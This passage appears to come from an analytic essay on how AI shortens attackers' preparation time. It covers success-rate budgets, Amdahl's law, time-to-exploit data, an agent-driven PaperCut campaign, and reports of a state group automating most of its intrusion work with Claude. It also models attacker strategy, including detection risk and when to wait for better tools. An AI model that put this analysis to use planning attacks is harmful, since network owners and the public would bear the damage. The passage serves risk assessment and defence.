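| 100 | $2,000 | 87% |

An evaluator who stopped after one run would probably report that the agent can't do the task, but an individual professional hacker with the $10,000 budget in RAND's OC2 category could pay for all hundred runs five times over. Reporting the success rate at several budgets would help for the same reason that completion-time curves do. If the rate is still climbing at the largest budget, that suggests the budget ran out before the agent reached its limit.

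With enough computing power, an actor can run a hundred copies of an agent at once, so a hundred attempts can finish in the same time as one. A hundred human attempts would require either many months or many recruits, who might reveal the plan. But extra copies can't shorten a single long run in which each step depends on the last.

The table probably overstates what money can buy. If the agent misunderstands the task in the same way every time, a hundred runs may do little better than one. The actor also has to recognise which run succeeded. This is easy when the output is a program that either works or doesn't, but hard when it is advice that takes weeks to try out.

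The target may also limit the number of attempts. NIST contrasts attacks that a model can rehearse many times against a local copy with attacks on a closely monitored remote system, where the model might need high accuracy on each attempt. For the first kind, an evaluator should allow about as many runs as the actor could make. For the second, the success rate of a single run is more useful, because a failed attempt may alert the defender.

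## How AI changes the time preparation takes

An AI system that helps an actor succeed can also change how long success takes, and it can do so in four ways:

- Faster steps: the actor does the same work in less time.
- Fewer failures: more attempts succeed, so the actor repeats less.
- Fewer people: one person does work that used to need several.
- New operations: the actor can finish something it couldn't have finished at all.

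Security companies don't always treat saving time as a separate kind of help from AI. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) sorts AI's help to actors at different skill levels into "expertise upgrade" and "scale upgrade", but it has no category for help that only saves time.

The earlier five-step project, with its mean duration of 36 weeks, shows how much the effects differ.

| Change | Mean duration | Weeks saved |
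|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 weeks | 0 |
| Planning takes 1 week instead of 4 | 33 weeks | 3 |
| Training takes 1 week instead of 6 | 36 weeks | 0 |
| 80% of building attempts succeed instead of 50% | 28.5 weeks | 7.5 |
| Each building attempt takes 5 weeks instead of 10 | 26 weeks | 10 |

Faster training doesn't save the team any time here because they still have to wait for acquisition. It would help a lone actor, who can't do training and acquisition at the same time and therefore needs 42 weeks on average. If training took one week, that person would need 37 weeks, almost as few as a pair needs without AI.

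The table can't show operations that are possible only with AI. For example, a beginner who could never build the product unaided might have a 20% chance of success per attempt with AI, and would then take 66 weeks on average. An assessor who measured only the time AI saves on operations people can already complete would miss this.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, an American computer architect, argued in 1967 that the parts of a calculation that can't run in parallel limit how much extra processors can help. The same reasoning applies to any sequence of work. If a part that takes up a share f of the total time becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by this factor:

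speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

Planning is 4 of the 36 weeks, so f is 11%. Making planning four times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.09. Even instant planning would leave 32 weeks of other work.

If AI made all computer work ten times faster, a 36-week operation that is 90% computer work would take about 7 weeks, while one that is 25% computer work would take about 28. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another, so f has to be a share of the critical path.

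### How quickly attackers use new flaws

AI should save the most time in cyber attacks, because most of their steps are digital. Researchers often measure "time to exploit", the time between the announcement of a software flaw (or the release of a patch for it) and the first known attack that exploits the flaw.

The average time from a patch's release to the first attacks, as measured by Google, fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was available. Those attackers already knew about the flaw, so the average doesn't measure how long they spent preparing. Most of the fall came before 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, Kutscher (2026)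 says the company doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches became "the direct result of AI".

Newer figures from two other security companies differ widely. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation in the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of exploitation in the first week. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) gives VulnCheck's median for the first half of the year as 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws, while VulnCheck counted all 495 flaws added to its list of exploited ones, whatever their age. Rapid7's figure is the better guide to how fast attackers can react when a serious flaw is announced.

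The drop in VulnCheck's median from 120 days to 80 may not mean that attackers are working faster, because a median can also fall when fewer old flaws join the list. Garrity also found that early exploitation had barely changed. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%.

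It is clearer that the number of exploited flaws has grown. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by two-thirds. But monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, so attackers also had more flaws to choose from. Google's researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to use AI to turn announcements of flaws into attacks.

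Vendors make stronger claims about the cause than these measurements support. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports Rapid7's view that AI and automation helped speed up attacks in 2025. Yet in the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. Some attackers may hide their use of AI or leave no sign of it, so the true share could be higher.

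Measuring preparation time from a flaw's announcement may also become less useful. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, starting from only a rough idea of what it concerned. An attacker who did the same could begin at the first rumour, so the measurement would leave out part of the preparation.

### The PaperCut campaign

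A public timeline shows when work began on one AI-assisted campaign. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, traced the campaign to a probably Russian-speaking attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since work began |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | PaperCut announces the flaws | |
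| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace | 0 |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Administrator control of that organisation's network | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign begins | 17 hours 45 minutes |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in | 2 days 1 hour |

The attacker took only four hours but started four days after the flaws were announced, so the first break-in came between four and five days after the announcement. That isn't much shorter than the 5.8 days that McQueen and colleagues used in 2005 as the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of a tool to exploit it. Cutting the four hours to one would hardly change the total.

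The attacker's short preparation drew on earlier work, as it did in Aum Shinrikyo's last attack. GreyNoise had been tracking attacks from the same internet address since early July, and the attacker's list of countries to avoid came from previous campaigns.

People still seem to have caused delays. The timeline has no entries between 21:00 and 07:00, which is midnight to 10:00 in Moscow, possibly because the attacker was asleep. The agents broke into systems at 395 identified organisations, but the attacker gained administrator control at only 12. GreyNoise attributes gaps of several days to the attacker's failure to follow up.

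Nobody ran the same campaign without AI, so the timeline can't show how many hours the agents saved. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, another company's investigation of the campaign, concluded that AI mainly reduced human effort, which is a saving in person-time. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* warns against assuming that attackers exploit every new flaw within four hours.

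In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had for the first time fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The evidence in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) includes a server where an AI framework compared software before and after patches. Eurasia Review points out that Google didn't show that all the framework's exploits worked.

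Many AI-written exploits don't work. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online. An attacker can still save time with an unreliable AI system if each attempt is quick. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while an AI system needs one hour and succeeds 10% of the time. On average, the expert needs 25 hours to get a working exploit and the AI system needs 10, provided that testing is quick and a failure doesn't alert the target.

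### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic can see how people, including some attackers, use its hosted Claude models. In mid-September 2025 it detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) presents the case as the first of its kind.

According to Anthropic's account in SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the intrusion work. If the automated work took no time and the remaining human work took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of five to ten times. This upper limit assumes that the automated share of the work previously took the same share of the time, and it excludes the time the group spent building its system. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports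 the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that outside specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's account.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis by Anthropic staff, found that GTG-1002 used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of less dangerous actors. The group differed from them in having a system that let Claude move through many stages of an attack without waiting for an operator, which might be where the time savings come from. A person still directed the final removal of data.

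Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques:

- 574 accounts (69%) used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malicious software.
- 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in.

Most of these actors were therefore getting help with preparation. Their use shifted slightly towards live operations in the second half of the year, and the share of actors the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain part of that increase. The rating combines intent, skill, the model's contribution and the likely impact, so it can't be converted into weeks of preparation saved. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and these accounts may not represent attackers in general.

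In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. It said such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) adds that people often oversaw the work instead of doing it themselves. These cases support the idea that attackers need fewer people, but the comparison with the previous year is Anthropic's own judgement.

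Tests in a simulated network avoid some of these problems because the evaluators set the task. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a simulated network attack that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. For a criminal group with its targets and tools ready, 20 hours could be most of the job. In the SolarWinds operation, at least 204 days passed between the first known access and the release of the altered software, and 20 hours is 0.4% of that. A model that finished the simulated attack in minutes would show that AI can greatly shorten the technical steps, but not necessarily the whole operation.

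### Operations that need materials

In a physical operation, the actor still has to obtain equipment, wait for deliveries and do much of the work by hand. Planning is the only step in the 36-week example that is almost entirely thinking and writing, and AI can save at most four weeks there. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is consistent with this, since the people with AI were clearly faster on only one task.

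AI can shorten the physical work without doing it. Advice on why an attempt failed could raise the next one's chance of success, and going from 50% to 80% saves more time than instant planning would. Better troubleshooting might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme more than faster planning, although it wouldn't have fixed the group's secrecy or its distrust of outsiders.

Automated laboratories could also save time. If they halved the time for each building attempt and for testing, the mean duration would fall from 36 weeks to 24. If AI also raised the success rate to 80%, the mean would fall to about 20 weeks, and the eight weeks of acquisition would make up 40% of it.

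However, an actor would need access to such a laboratory. Buying and installing the equipment would lengthen acquisition, and using somebody else's would give the owner a chance to notice the project. Some materials and processes also can't be hurried. The opposing view is therefore most convincing for actors who already have legitimate access to a well-equipped laboratory, and weaker for a group working in makeshift facilities.

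### More attempts, less exposure and impatient actors

If each operation takes 28.5 weeks instead of 36, a group that starts a new one as soon as it finishes the last can complete 1.8 a year instead of 1.4. This increase raises the number of attempts per actor in the annual cyber risk model by Murray and colleagues.

Shorter preparation also lowers the chance of being detected before finishing. With a constant 5% monthly risk of discovery, an actor that never gives up has a 66% chance of finishing the 36-week project. Cutting planning to one week raises this to 69%, and an 80% success rate in building raises it to 72%. Both changes together raise it to 74%.

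This benefit disappears if working faster makes the actor easier to notice. Google's researchers say that current automated attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them, although the researchers expect the tools to become stealthier. A six-month operation with a 5% monthly risk of detection has a 74% chance of staying hidden. If AI halves the time but triples the monthly risk, the chance falls to 61%.

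The effect on impatient actors can be larger than either of these. Suppose 100 groups consider the 36-week project. Sixty will spend 10 weeks on it, 30 will spend 24 weeks and 10 will spend a year. If we leave out detection, the expected number that finish is:

| Change | Groups with 24 weeks | Groups with a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Planning takes 1 week | 15 | 8.8 | 23.8 |
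| 80% of building attempts succeed | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both | 24 | 9.9 | 33.9 |

Faster planning saves only three weeks, compared with 7.5 for better building, but it produces far more successes. It cuts the shortest possible duration from 26 weeks to 23, so the 30 groups willing to spend 24 weeks can finish. Better building leaves the minimum at 26 weeks, so those groups still give up too early. The result would reverse if they were willing to spend 30 weeks. An assessor therefore needs to know how many actors are willing to spend slightly less time than an operation takes, which the average number of weeks saved doesn't show.

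### When defenders speed up too

Defenders can use the same AI systems to find flaws and fix them before an attacker is ready. Garrity found confirmed attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers discovered with AI help, and argues that wider access to advanced models is more likely to benefit defenders than attackers.

Amdahl's law limits defenders too, because finding a flaw is only the first step in removing it. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites Verizon's finding that the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 days to 43. If AI helps defenders find flaws faster but not install patches faster, attackers may learn about more flaws from the announcements while many systems remain exposed.

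When an attack depends on a secret flaw, faster discovery of flaws is a bigger threat the longer the attack takes to prepare. Suppose preparation takes a year, and each month there is a 2% chance that somebody finds and fixes the flaw. The flaw has a 78% chance of lasting the year. Now suppose AI raises the monthly chance to 8% and halves the preparation time. The flaw then has a 61% chance of lasting the six months, so the attacker is worse off despite preparing twice as fast.

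### Whether to wait for better tools

An actor that expects better AI might delay. If preparation takes T weeks now and would take T′ weeks with a tool that arrives in w weeks, waiting leads to an earlier finish only if:

w + T′ < T

If a tool raises building success from 50% to 80%, T is 36 weeks and T′ is 28.5 weeks, so waiting for the tool saves time only if the wait is shorter than 7.5 weeks.

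The actor can often do better by starting now and adopting the tool when it arrives. This tool doesn't help with planning or acquisition, which take the first 12 weeks anyway:

| Tool arrives in week | Start now, never use it | Wait for it, then start | Start now, use it on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 weeks | 32.5 weeks | 28.5 weeks |
| 12 | 36 weeks | 40.5 weeks | 28.5 weeks |
| 22 | 36 weeks | 50.5 weeks | 32.3 weeks |

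Waiting makes more sense if early work would be wasted or if preparation is risky. In the last row, the actor faces a 5% monthly risk of discovery while preparing and none while waiting. Waiting raises its chance of finishing from 69% to 72%, with a delay of about 18 weeks. A patient state service might accept that, but a group with a one-year horizon would use up nearly half the year before starting.

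Repeated improvements give long projects more reason to wait than short ones. Suppose a new model comes out every 13 weeks and cuts the preparation time for any project started with it by a quarter. The actor can't switch models partway through. For a project that would take 104 weeks today, the choices are:

| Weeks spent waiting | Preparation after that | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 weeks | 104 weeks |
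| 13 | 78 weeks | 91 weeks |
| 26 | 58.5 weeks | 84.5 weeks |
| 39 | 43.9 weeks | 82.9 weeks |
| 52 | 32.9 weeks | 84.9 weeks |

The actor finishes soonest if it waits for three new models. With a 36-week project, however, it would finish sooner by starting at once, because waiting 13 weeks would shorten the work by only nine weeks.

These figures overstate the benefit of waiting because they are based on the assumption that each model shortens every part of the work. If deliveries and manual work that AI couldn't speed up took half of the 104 weeks, the first new model would save 13 weeks, the same time the actor had waited for it. An actor that waited for a second model would finish later than if it had started straight away.
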